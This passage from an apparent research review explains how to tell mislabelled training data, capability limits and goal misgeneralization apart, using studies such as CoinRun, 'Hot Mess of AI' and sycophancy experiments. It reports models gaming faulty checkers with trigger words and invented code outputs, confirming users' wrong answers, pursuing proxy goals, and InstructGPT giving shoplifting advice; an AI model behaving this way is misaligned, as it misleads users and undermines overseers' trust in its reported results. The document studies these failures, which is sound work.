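The worst results come from errors that a model can learn to trigger. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on arithmetic. Moderate random errors mostly just slowed learning. They then made the checker accept any response containing a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". Responses that began with "Certainly" usually still did the arithmetic correctly, while those that mentioned Python tended to contain code with an invented output.

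A checker's error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one, and the model stopped improving at a mediocre level. A checker that accepted errors on only one side made fewer mistakes at first but produced a worse model, probably because it rewarded consistent over- or underestimation.

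Similar failures happen even when nobody has sabotaged the checker. Gupta and Joshi report that one model trained against an AI judge that was easy to fool ended up answering "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. But they also describe faulty programming tests that inflated the training reward by about 8 points and barely changed accuracy on new problems, apparently because the model never learned to exploit them.

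### Telling a learned error from misgeneralization

In another experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker rejected every answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to do the arithmetic in Chinese, even though the questions were in English. This was what the rewards trained it to do, but it would look like misgeneralization to someone who saw only the finished model, since the model is competent but follows a rule that no user would want.

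The cause of sycophancy is just as hard to identify from a model's behaviour alone. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned models on conversations in which a user correctly worked out the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant confirmed it. Every label was correct, but the models learned to confirm wrong answers too, such as 8 for 48 and 18. Biased labels could have produced the same behaviour, so the investigator has to inspect the labels.

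A random sample of labels may not reveal errors concentrated in one kind of message. Among 500 random labels from the spam dataset, an auditor would expect to find about ten foreign invoices, six of them mislabelled. That is an overall error rate of 1.2%, which most people would consider excellent. If the auditor instead drew 50 labels from foreign invoices, where the filter fails, about 30 would be wrong.

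The people who review labels need checking too. Chong and colleagues found that some workers paid to verify suspect labels had spent too little time to read the text. Stricter screening raised agreement between workers checking Amazon product reviews from 0.014 to 0.556, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The failing model itself is a poor choice of reviewer. Africa and Mani tested seven ways of training sycophantic models to be consistent with their own outputs, and all seven increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it.

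## What repeated samples and larger models show about an error

Checking labels requires access to the training data, which outside investigators rarely have. A simpler test, which requires only access to the model, is to ask it the failed question many times. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem on only 2% of attempts therefore has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts.

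If all hundred attempts fail, the model's success rate on that prompt is probably below 3%, since at a 3% rate it would fail a hundred times in a row only about 5% of the time. The model may still have the ability, because a different prompt might raise the rate.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) sampled models up to 10,000 times per problem. A small Llama model found the right answer at least once for 82.9% of a set of maths problems in 100 attempts, and for 98.4% in 10,000. The methods tried for picking out the right answer hardly improved over that range; the largest gain was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The model could often produce a correct answer that neither it nor its users could reliably identify.

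By contrast, every model in the older Pythia family failed every programming-contest problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training included too little code. A capability limit should produce consistent failure like this, but a faulty test can too. A larger Llama model solved all but one of 128 grade-school problems, and the answer key for the remaining problem was wrong. It listed a gambler's average loss over three horse races as $3 instead of $3.50.

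### Lucky guesses and rare successes

Guessing makes repeated sampling unreliable on multiple-choice questions. A model that picks at random from four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. Numerical answers can have the same problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested a Qwen model on a set of probability problems that had only 30 distinct answers. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the model solved every problem at least once.

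One safeguard against lucky guesses is to count only the problems that a model solves in at least some minimum share of its attempts. The Qwen model solved 14.9% of unfamiliar maths problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1.1% in at least four fifths. Another safeguard is to read the reasoning. Brown and colleagues checked 105 solutions that had reached the expected answer to grade-school problems and found valid reasoning in over 90%. Guessing is less of a concern for programming problems, because random code is very unlikely to pass a good set of tests.

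Researchers have also used repeated sampling to test whether training adds an ability or only brings out one the model already had. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when both had many attempts. On one maths benchmark, the original model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Of 25 grade-school problems that an original model solved in under 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one solution with correct reasoning.

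On this evidence, the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Dragoi and colleagues object that on their probability problems, the original model's advantage came from very rare successes, and its score dropped sharply when they required it to be right in at least 2.5% of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard training can't learn from a problem the model never solves, because no attempt earns a reward, and argues that a better sequence of problems can extend a model's abilities. So a low success rate is a reason to try elicitation before concluding that an ability is missing, but the investigator still has to decide how often a model must succeed to count as having the ability.

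### Whether the wrong answers agree

A model that guesses should give a variety of wrong answers, while one with a false belief should repeat the same one. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, gave models two versions of the documents for each question. Google's Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get the second version wrong when it had got the first wrong as when it had got the first right. The figure for other models ranged from 3.0 to 6.8, and the paper concludes that most errors came from false beliefs.

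That conclusion doesn't follow from the ratio alone. Suppose a model has a random 50% chance of missing each question in a tenth of the set, and never misses the rest. After an error, its chance of another error on the same question is 50%. After a success, the chance is 2.6%, because most successes come from questions it never misses. The ratio is 19, even though every error is random. Checking whether the two wrong answers match would be a better test.

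Consistency is a useful but limited sign of accuracy. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 as judges of other models' answers. The odds of being wrong were about eight times as high for inconsistent verdicts as for consistent ones, but 60% of errors came from consistent verdicts. Someone without the right answers could not have found those errors by resampling.

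### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this distinction into a measure. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is total variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent. Researchers introduced this measure to study whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically, which they compare to an industrial accident.

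The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions on topics such as the model's attitude to being shut down. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function.

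Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning, or the number of actions it took, on all these tasks. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, but long attempts were also much more incoherent than short attempts at the same question, even though accuracy was similar. Combining several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts.

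The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy general-knowledge questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. It rose similarly on the hardest questions for Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3. In the small imitation models, bias fell faster than variance as size increased. Hägele and colleagues concluded that scale alone is unlikely to remove inconsistent errors.

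The method assumes that every answer in the key is correct. If the key is wrong and a model gives the true answer every time, the method would attribute all of the apparent error to bias and record a mistake in the key as a consistent failure of the model.

### An objection to the measure

Graham and colleagues argue that the measure can rise simply because a model becomes more accurate. In the main experiments on model size, each sample was a single letter. The method averages the samples by multiplying probabilities together, and it gives options that a sample didn't choose a probability close to zero. The "average" is therefore almost entirely the most common answer. If that answer is correct, the method finds almost no bias and counts almost all the error as variance.

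Error-incoherence on one question is approximately (1 − m) / (1 − g), where m is the share of samples with the most common answer and g is the share with the correct answer. The table applies this formula to five invented cases.

| Correct answer | Wrong answers | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | About 1 |
| 60% | 40% | About 1 |
| 45% | 30% and 25% | About 1 |
| 45% | 55%, all the same | 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82 |
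| 10% | 90%, all the same | 0.10 / 0.90 ≈ 0.11 |

A model that is right 99% of the time therefore gets the highest possible incoherence score. A model that is right 45% of the time scores about 1 if its wrong answers are split among different answers, and about 0.82 if they are all the same.

This can create a trend with model size. Suppose a small model gives the same wrong answer to one question in all ten samples and answers another correctly in six out of ten. It makes 14 errors, of which 4 count as variance, so its score is 0.29. A larger model always answers the first question correctly and gets the second right in eight out of ten. It makes 2 errors, both of which count as variance, so its score is 1. The larger model is more accurate and at least as consistent on each question, yet it looks far less coherent by this measure.

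A related problem arises with software tests, where error-incoherence on a single test equals the pass rate. If a model's code passes a test in a fraction q of runs, the formulas used by Hägele and colleagues give an error of 1 − q and a variance of q(1 − q). Dividing the variance by the error gives q.

Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data with four other measures:

- how widely the answers spread
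- how often two samples disagree
- how often a sample differs from the most common answer
- how often a model misses a question that it usually gets right

On the science questions and the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures were lower for the largest models in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families than for the smallest. This is strong evidence that the larger models in these families contradict themselves less, even where error-incoherence rises.

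The findings on reasoning length are harder to dismiss. Error-incoherence rose on questions that took longer reasoning, even though models were less accurate on them and lower accuracy should tend to reduce it. The questions themselves may still partly explain the rise, since a long argument can make more of the options look plausible.

There seems to be no public reply to this objection, but the researchers responded to an earlier one. A blog post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that a model with tiny errors could still count as highly incoherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that such a model would be less worrying because any unwanted goal would probably change from one run to the next. The team also revised its summary to clarify that the measure describes how errors divide between bias and variance, regardless of how many there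 are. That answers a complaint about wording, but it doesn't explain why the measure should rise when a model merely becomes more accurate.

The blog post also makes a distinction that matters more for diagnosis, between bias that comes from inability and bias that comes from inclination. A model that always forgets to carry a digit and one that always flatters its user both make consistent errors, and wrong labels could produce either habit. An investigator who finds high bias therefore knows that there is a pattern to explain, but not what caused it.

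### Ambiguity and indifference

A model's answers can vary without it being confused, either because the question has several reasonable readings, as in the shutdown tests, or because the model has no preference between the options. Graham and colleagues discuss an experiment in which models had to choose between saving lives in one country or another. The models' choices varied, and researchers interpreted the frequencies as preferences. When another team added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

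Asking the same question in different words can help separate these explanations. *Latent Coherence* (2026) asks models for related probabilities in three different wordings and measures how far the probabilities are from adding up. If the gap changes sign between wordings, the model is probably just sensitive to wording. If the gap is similar under all three, the model's judgements contradict one another.

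Graham and colleagues designed their 175 questions to exclude ambiguity and indifference. One is whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Each model answered each question 20 times, and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged which answers were incompatible. The leading OpenAI and Anthropic models gave 20 compatible answers on 71% to 94% of the questions.

Narrowly fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 did much worse. When asked who it was, the original model answered consistently, but a version fine-tuned on insecure code gave five incompatible identities in 20 answers. Across all the questions, this version averaged the equivalent of about 2.4 positions, while the leading models averaged barely more than one. Another version, fine-tuned on details from Adolf Hitler's biography, often claimed to be Hitler. But it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when users asked who they themselves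 were, which suggests a loose association more than a stable persona.

Researchers who use models like these to study how narrow training can produce broad misbehaviour usually count bad answers. A count can't distinguish a model with a stable bad goal from one that switches between incompatible roles. Lost ability may explain some of the inconsistency, since the insecure-code model's score on grade-school maths fell from 94% to 78%. But several other inconsistent versions scored no worse on that test than before. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored consistency in two models fine-tuned on politically slanted economics answers.

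Twenty samples are enough to find frequent contradictions but not rare ones. If a model takes a different position in 2% of its answers, 20 samples will miss it about two thirds of the time. The questions also resemble situations that post-training already covers, so they may favour the leading models.

### Which errors change with model size

Another test is to ask larger models the same question. Errors due to a capability limit should become less common with size, and many do. Accuracy improved with size in all three model families that Hägele and colleagues compared. Errors in the answer key should remain, because a better model can't fix the key. Errors caused by systematic mislabeling may also remain or even increase, as in the foreign-invoice example.

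Misgeneralization can also get worse with model size. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a task called hindsight neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking. The prompt contains correctly judged examples in which good bets won and bad ones lost. The model then sees a bet whose outcome doesn't match its odds, such as a bad bet that won. Winning is a proxy, a feature that coincides with the intended one in the examples but can differ from it elsewhere. Small models did about as well as chance, and larger ones did worse, apparently because they picked up the proxy more readily. These results date from 2023, so they illustrate how such errors can grow but may not apply to current models.

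Other factors can easily produce the same trend. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 benchmark problems on which large models did worse than small ones, averaging 41.5% against 66.1%. Some of that gap is inevitable because the problems were selected for showing it. As the title indicates, requiring short answers reversed the ranking, so the large models probably had the ability to solve these problems but failed to use it when their answers were long-winded.

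*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined 375 cases in which a larger model that interprets images and text did worse than a smaller one. When both models reasoned step by step, the typical gap disappeared, though a clear gap remained in about a quarter of cases. The disappearance of the typical gap overstates how much the larger models improved, because the smaller model became less accurate in 251 cases. The larger models still missed more than half of the questions they had originally lost.

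Larger models also often differ from smaller ones in ways other than size. They may have seen more of the test during training, which could make an error less frequent without any gain in ability. Developers may also have post-trained them differently. Comparing models from one family on newly written questions, with the same instructions and the same limit on reasoning length, reduces these problems.

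## Testing whether a model competently pursues the wrong goal

A mistake that recurs in every sample is systematic, but it could come from a missing ability or from an unintended rule. Investigators can often tell which by finding a proxy that coincides with the intended goal throughout training, then building situations where the two require different behaviour. They record which one the model follows and how skilfully it acts. A model that acts incompetently probably lacks an ability, while one that pursues the proxy as skilfully as before has misgeneralized.

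Only some new situations can help show whether a model is pursuing the intended goal or a proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal criterion. A situation can't separate the two goals if every optimal way of pursuing the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. It may separate them if at least one optimal way of pursuing the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than some chosen amount. In the paper's example, a mouse learns to find cheese in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top left corner. When the cheese is there, "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" require the same route. Moving the cheese usually separates the two goals, but not if the new spot is on the way to the corner.

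### The CoinRun experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known test of this kind. It used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with the coin always next to the wall at the right-hand end. Every reward was correct, but an agent that ran to the end regardless of the coin would have earned as much as one that pursued the coin.

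When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this result to explain goal misgeneralization.

Langosco and colleagues counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and a goal failure when it reached the end without getting the coin. They measured capability failures on training levels, where the coin was typically at the end, so that count doesn't directly show how well the agent coped once the coin had moved. But an agent has to survive the whole level to commit a goal failure, so each goal failure is also evidence of skill.

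An agent that runs the length of a level will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers calculated how often an agent would collect a coin it couldn't see. The real agent collected the coin somewhat more often than this baseline, so the coin may have attracted it slightly. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training method and found that making the coin invisible barely changed the agent's score. In both versions, the coin had little or no influence on where the agent went.

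### How much variation changes the result

Langosco and colleagues also trained new agents on levels where the coin was sometimes in a random place. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the number of goal failures, and more randomization reduced the number further. This suggests the original agent could have learned the right rule but learned the wrong one. The result isn't conclusive, because 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels, enough for an agent to practise reaching coins in awkward places.

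The replication by Shah and colleagues reduces this doubt. They trained agents with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and these agents then collected coins anywhere in the level. The agents had never practised on coins in the first four fifths, so varying the coin's position in training probably changed what they pursued more than what they could do.

The 2% figure doesn't carry over to other tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the proxy and the intended goal differed. In a game where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough to stop agents from going to the dish instead of the cheese. Ordinary training needed about 10% in the game with cheese in the corner and in another with keys and chests.

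The researchers prove that training can still produce an agent that follows the proxy when a small share of levels separates the two goals. Suppose each level is worth at most one point and 1% of levels separate the goals. An agent that always follows the proxy then loses at most 0.01 points per level on average. If training stops within 0.01 points of the best possible average, it can stop at this agent. The theorem shows only that this is possible. Whether it happens depends on which rule is easier for the agent to learn.

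Variation can help only if developers know what to vary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues partly automate the search for useful variations with an algorithm that favours levels with high regret, where the agent scores far below the best possible score. In most of their experiments, the algorithm picked out the rare levels where the intended and wrong goals call for different behaviour. But regret is also high on levels that are too hard for the agent, so high regret alone doesn't show that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal.

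### Several proxies can fit the same behaviour

The rule "move right" would explain the CoinRun agent's behaviour, but the agent might instead have learned to head for the tall wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. If it had learned to head for the wall, it should have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

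The agent also had a critic, a component that estimated future reward and helped train the component that chose actions. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. So the two components had learned different proxies. An investigator who examined only the critic would have predicted that the agent would stay at the wall.

The wall test ruled out one alternative, but others remain. The agent might have learned to move away from its starting point, which an investigator could test by starting it at the right-hand end. Each new test narrows the set of rules that fit, but no finite number of tests leaves exactly one. For many purposes this doesn't matter, because all the remaining rules ignore the coin, but it makes the agent's behavior hard to predict in situations where those rules lead to different actions.

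Sometimes the training data don't determine which rule is the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The agent therefore followed colour over shape, but whether that is misgeneralization or correct generalization depends on whether the developers wanted it to reach lines or yellow things. The training rewards were the same for both goals.

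Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue ring, some with one goal and others with two in succession. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that were new to it. For these agents, shape usually mattered more than colour, so an investigator can't assume that an agent will prefer the same kind of proxy in a different maze.

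Agents in this study also kept some preference for features of their first goal after training on a second. For example, an agent trained to reach one object and then another might later pursue something that resembles the first. The source of an unwanted goal may therefore lie in earlier stages of training as well as the latest one.

### Comparing goal-seekers with fixed policies

"Skilful" is a loose standard, so Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal one. Their method takes the path an agent followed and asks which of two groups explains it better. The first group consists of goal-seekers, each of which tries to reach some goal and occasionally moves at random. The second consists of fixed policies, which respond to what is in front of them without aiming at anything. The probability of a path under each group is a weighted average:

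P(path | goal-seekers) = sum over goals of P(goal) × P(path | goal)

P(path | fixed policies) = sum over policies of P(policy) × P(path | policy)

An agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average, the goal-seekers explain its paths better than the fixed policies do. The same calculation shows which goals fit the paths best.

The researchers tested this on a 20-by-20 grid. Each goal-seeker aimed for one square, and each fixed policy chose its next move based on the type of square directly ahead. The table shows the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation. The last column gives the probability that the path came from a goal-seeker.

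| Path | Goal-seekers | Fixed policies | Probability of a goal-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | Over 99.9% |
| Goes straight to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | Over 99.9% |
| Wanders at random unless it comes across a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 6.7% |
| Goes straight to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | Over 99.9% |

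On these figures, the goal-seekers explain the path to the old location about eight million times better than the fixed policies do. The method also correctly classifies the wandering path as not goal-directed. The paths in the second and fourth rows both head directly for a goal, so telling them apart also requires the reward.

This is a modest test, because the researchers generated the paths from hand-written rules instead of taking them from trained agents. The two failures are also very different, since one is a direct route and the other is mostly random movement. The result also depends on which fixed policies the second group includes. If it includes rules as complex as "keep moving right and jump over whatever is in the way", a CoinRun agent that follows that rule could count as a fixed policy. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is usually hard to choose a sensible set of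 goals and weights, and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments. The method is mainly useful for clarifying what "pursues a goal" means.

### Requiring the ability to pursue the intended goal

An agent can be good at pursuing the proxy and still be unable to achieve the intended goal. Imagine a CoinRun agent that runs skilfully to the end of a level but has never learned to jump high enough to reach a coin on a tall platform. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, its failure to get the coin counts as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability. Their definition has three conditions, all of which apply to the new situation:

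- The model has the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal.
- Its behaviour isn't consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

As before, a model has a capability if a little tuning, by prompting or fine-tuning, gets it to do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning.

Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a simple program that books flights for a user, Alice. It scores each flight on cost, number of stops and whether it is a night flight, and learns the weights from two of her past choices. Both times she took a nonstop night flight over alternatives with a stop. She dislikes high prices and night flights, but dislikes stops even more. The program correctly learns to avoid stops, but also learns to score expensive flights and night flights higher, which fits both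 choices as well as her real preferences do. When it chooses between new flights, it books the one she would like least.

Tuning this program means changing its three weights. It is capable of booking the flight Alice wants, because some setting of the weights would make it do so, so its failure is goal misgeneralization. It isn't capable of choosing the itinerary with the fewest daytime flights, because it doesn't record that information and no change to the weights would help.

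The boundary is less clear for a neural network, since tuning can also teach it a new skill. The original CoinRun experiment is incomplete by this definition, because Langosco and colleagues trained new agents on varied levels instead of briefly tuning the old one. The old agent could almost certainly have passed, given how well it moved around the levels, but that is an inference from its other skills.

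### When a wrong goal looks like incompetence

Goals and capabilities are hardest to tell apart when the task is to make a judgement. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, discusses a system for detecting skin cancer that had learned to associate rulers in photographs with malignant tumours. A doctor would just consider such a system bad at detecting cancer, even though it may be very good at spotting rulers.

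Failures in planning agents are similarly hard to classify. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that imagine a future state and then try to reach it. Most of them accepted impossible targets, which led to erratic behaviour. They performed significantly better with a component that estimated whether a target was reachable. The original agents could fairly be described as pursuing the wrong target, or as unable to tell a good target from a bad one.

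One episode can also contain both kinds of failure. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where keys open chests and only opening a chest earns a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When they reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need, a clear case of following a proxy. But it also sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to pick up the already collected keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which looks more like confusion.

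The best response to this objection is to score the model on the proxy as well as on the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this with their maze agents. Those trained on too few varied levels scored low on the intended goal but high on the proxy, which an incompetent agent wouldn't do. An investigator could do the same for the cancer detector by photographing each lesion with and without a ruler. If the diagnosis changes with the ruler, the errors come from a rule that the system applies reliably. This check works only if the investigator has thought of the right proxy. Otherwise, a model that skilfully pursues an unsuspected goal can look incompetent.

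### Whether "goal" is the right word

Calling these learned rules "goals" may claim too much. Hadshar points out that people can observe a system's behaviour but not what it has learned. She quotes an interview with Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, who described the term as something of a shorthand and said that a system might just be following the wrong heuristic.

The objection is especially strong for language models. In 2022, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind, a prompt with ten worked examples. In each one, the model asked a user for the values of two unknown variables before it evaluated an expression. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when asked to evaluate "6 + 2", it replied "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The researchers describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering,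 but this behavior could equally be called a habit.

Their definition allows for this because it only requires a model to behave in a way that accomplishes some task well, not to represent a goal internally or want anything. Hadshar similarly replies that a capable system that acts as if it has the wrong goal is misaligned in practice, whatever is going on inside it.

That reply is enough for judging whether the system failed, but not for predicting what it will do next. A system that pursues a goal should find another route when its usual one is blocked, while one that follows a habit may repeat the habit. Attributing a goal to a system therefore implies more about its behaviour in new situations than attributing a habit does, and it needs more evidence.

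Brown and Young used some of a trained agent's choices between objects to give each object a single score for how strongly it attracted the agent. The scores then predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require the agent's preferences among unfamiliar objects to be this consistent. This is a good reason to say that these agents have preferences, but they are small networks in mazes, and language models would have to be tested separately.

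### Tests on language models

The CoinRun design also works well for sycophancy. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on conversations in which the user is always right about the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Africa and Mani later used the same kind of conversations. Because the user is always right, "agree with the user" and "agree if the user is right" fit the training data equally well.

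The researchers then tested how often the model would confirm wrong answers and whether it could solve problems when given no proposed answer. The second test serves the same purpose as the capability count in CoinRun. If a model confirms a wrong answer to a problem it can solve alone, missing capability doesn't explain the error.

Training made the model sycophantic. In their work on larger models, Africa and Mani excluded runs where this training failed to produce the unwanted behaviour, so their results can't show how often models learn the wrong rule from data like this.

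Wichers and colleagues also reversed a proxy's link with the right answer, rather than only breaking it. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. In the test data, reviews that mentioned ambiance had the lower scores. Reversal makes the cause of errors easier to see, because a model that is bad at judging reviews should rate some too high and some too low in both groups, while one that relies on the word "ambiance" should rate reviews that mention it too high and the others too low.

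Both experiments require knowing that the training labels were correct, which is rarely possible with a commercial model. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that gave detailed advice on shoplifting even though OpenAI had trained it to be harmless. It may have learned to be informative from innocent questions and applied this to harmful ones. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have rewarded answers like this. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that raters had disagreed about such cases, and Shah and colleagues concluded that the cause was unclear.

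Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) controlled more tightly for ability in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They put one of two tags, A or B, in front of the same multiple-choice science questions, then fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers correctly under tag A and refuses to answer under tag B, while "Bob" does the reverse. After this fine-tuning, the model imitated each character about half the time.

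Next, they trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions with tag A only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under tag A and fell from 40% to zero under tag B. The questions were the same under both tags, so the model hadn't lost the knowledge it needed. Training on tag B instead produced the opposite result.

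The researchers attribute this to the training changing how often each character appeared but not how it behaved. If Alice gives a share w of the responses and Bob gives the rest, the average reward is w times Alice's average reward plus (1 − w) times Bob's. Under tag A, Alice's average reward is higher, so increasing w raises the overall average, and training keeps increasing w until Bob has almost disappeared. Alice's behavior under tag B does not affect this calculation.

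In a more informative variation, each character gave the letter after the correct one instead of refusing, answering C when the right answer was B. A refusal doesn't demonstrate much skill, but a model can reliably give the next letter only if it can identify the right answer. Its mistakes are therefore evidence of ability, much as the CoinRun agent showed its skill by running past the coin. Barzdukas and colleagues again found that training on either tag worsened performance on the other.

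The researchers taught the model both characters in advance, so the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can select a rule that fails elsewhere, but not how often such rules arise naturally. In another version, the tags were years. Training on tasks marked 2025 improved the model on those tasks, but it still did badly on tasks marked 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks did not improve it on 2027 tasks. A developer who kept retraining this model on the latest tasks would see good results every year, but each released model would fail on the next year's tasks.

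## Fine-tuning on a few examples to see whether an ability is present

The CoinRun agent showed its skill by running the whole level, but many failures are less informative. If a model always gets one kind of question wrong, its answers may not show whether it could have done better. An investigator who can train the model can use a fine-tuning probe, which means training it on a few correct examples of the task it fails and then testing it again. Shah and colleagues' definition of capability relies on the same idea.

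### Inoculation by fine-tuning

*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) introduced the method to explain why language models failed on "challenge" datasets, which altered the questions in a standard benchmark in ways that didn't trouble people. The models might have failed because their original training data lacked such questions, or because that type of model couldn't handle them. The name compares fine-tuning on a few altered questions to giving a patient a small dose of a pathogen to see whether they can adapt.

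The procedure starts with a model that does well on the original test and badly on the altered one. The investigator trains it further on a small sample of altered questions, stops when accuracy on a separate set of original questions no longer improves, and repeats both tests. Liu and colleagues describe three clear outcomes, though real results can fall between them.

| After the extra training | What Liu and colleagues infer |
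|---|---|
| The model does well on both tests | The original training data lacked variety |
| Neither score changes | This type of model has a more basic weakness |
| The score on the original test drops | The two datasets conflict, for example because a shortcut works in only one of them |

The main experiments used a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. One altered test added the phrase "and true is true" to the second sentence, which increases the overlap in wording between some pairs. Another added "and false is not true", because models tended to treat negative words as a sign of contradiction. Fine-tuning the ESIM network on 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the number in its original training set, closed over 90% of the performance gap on both tests without harming its performance on the original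 test.

ESIM could therefore learn to ignore a pointless phrase, so a capability limit is an unlikely explanation. The result doesn't show which of the other explanations is right. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of variety in the training data, which is a coverage gap. But a model that uses "not" as a cue for "contradiction" has also learned a proxy, so misgeneralization describes the failure equally well.

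On two other tests, fine-tuning barely helped. One contained spelling mistakes, such as "ordets" for "orders". A model that processes whole words might treat "ordets" as unknown, but a version of ESIM that read individual letters did no better, which suggests that the weakness had another cause. The other test lengthened the first sentence by repeating "and true is true" five times. ESIM's accuracy there was only 2.5% lower than on the original test, so fine-tuning had little lost accuracy to recover.

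The test of numerical reasoning gave a more puzzling result. ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples, and a second network did so after 750, though both got worse on the original test. It would be surprising if 100 examples had taught ESIM to do algebra or uncovered an ability to do it. Liu and colleagues found that three rules were enough to do well:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction".
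2. If the second sentence contains either phrase, answer "neutral".
3. Otherwise, answer "implied".

These rules give the right answer to 6,233 of the 7,596 questions, or 82%, without any arithmetic, so a model needed only a few verbal cues to close the gap. The drop on the original test was a useful warning, because the cues don't work there. Something similar probably happened with a reading test that had a misleading sentence at the end of each passage. After 400 examples, one model had closed more than 60% of the gap but did worse on ordinary passages, probably because it had learned to ignore the last sentence.

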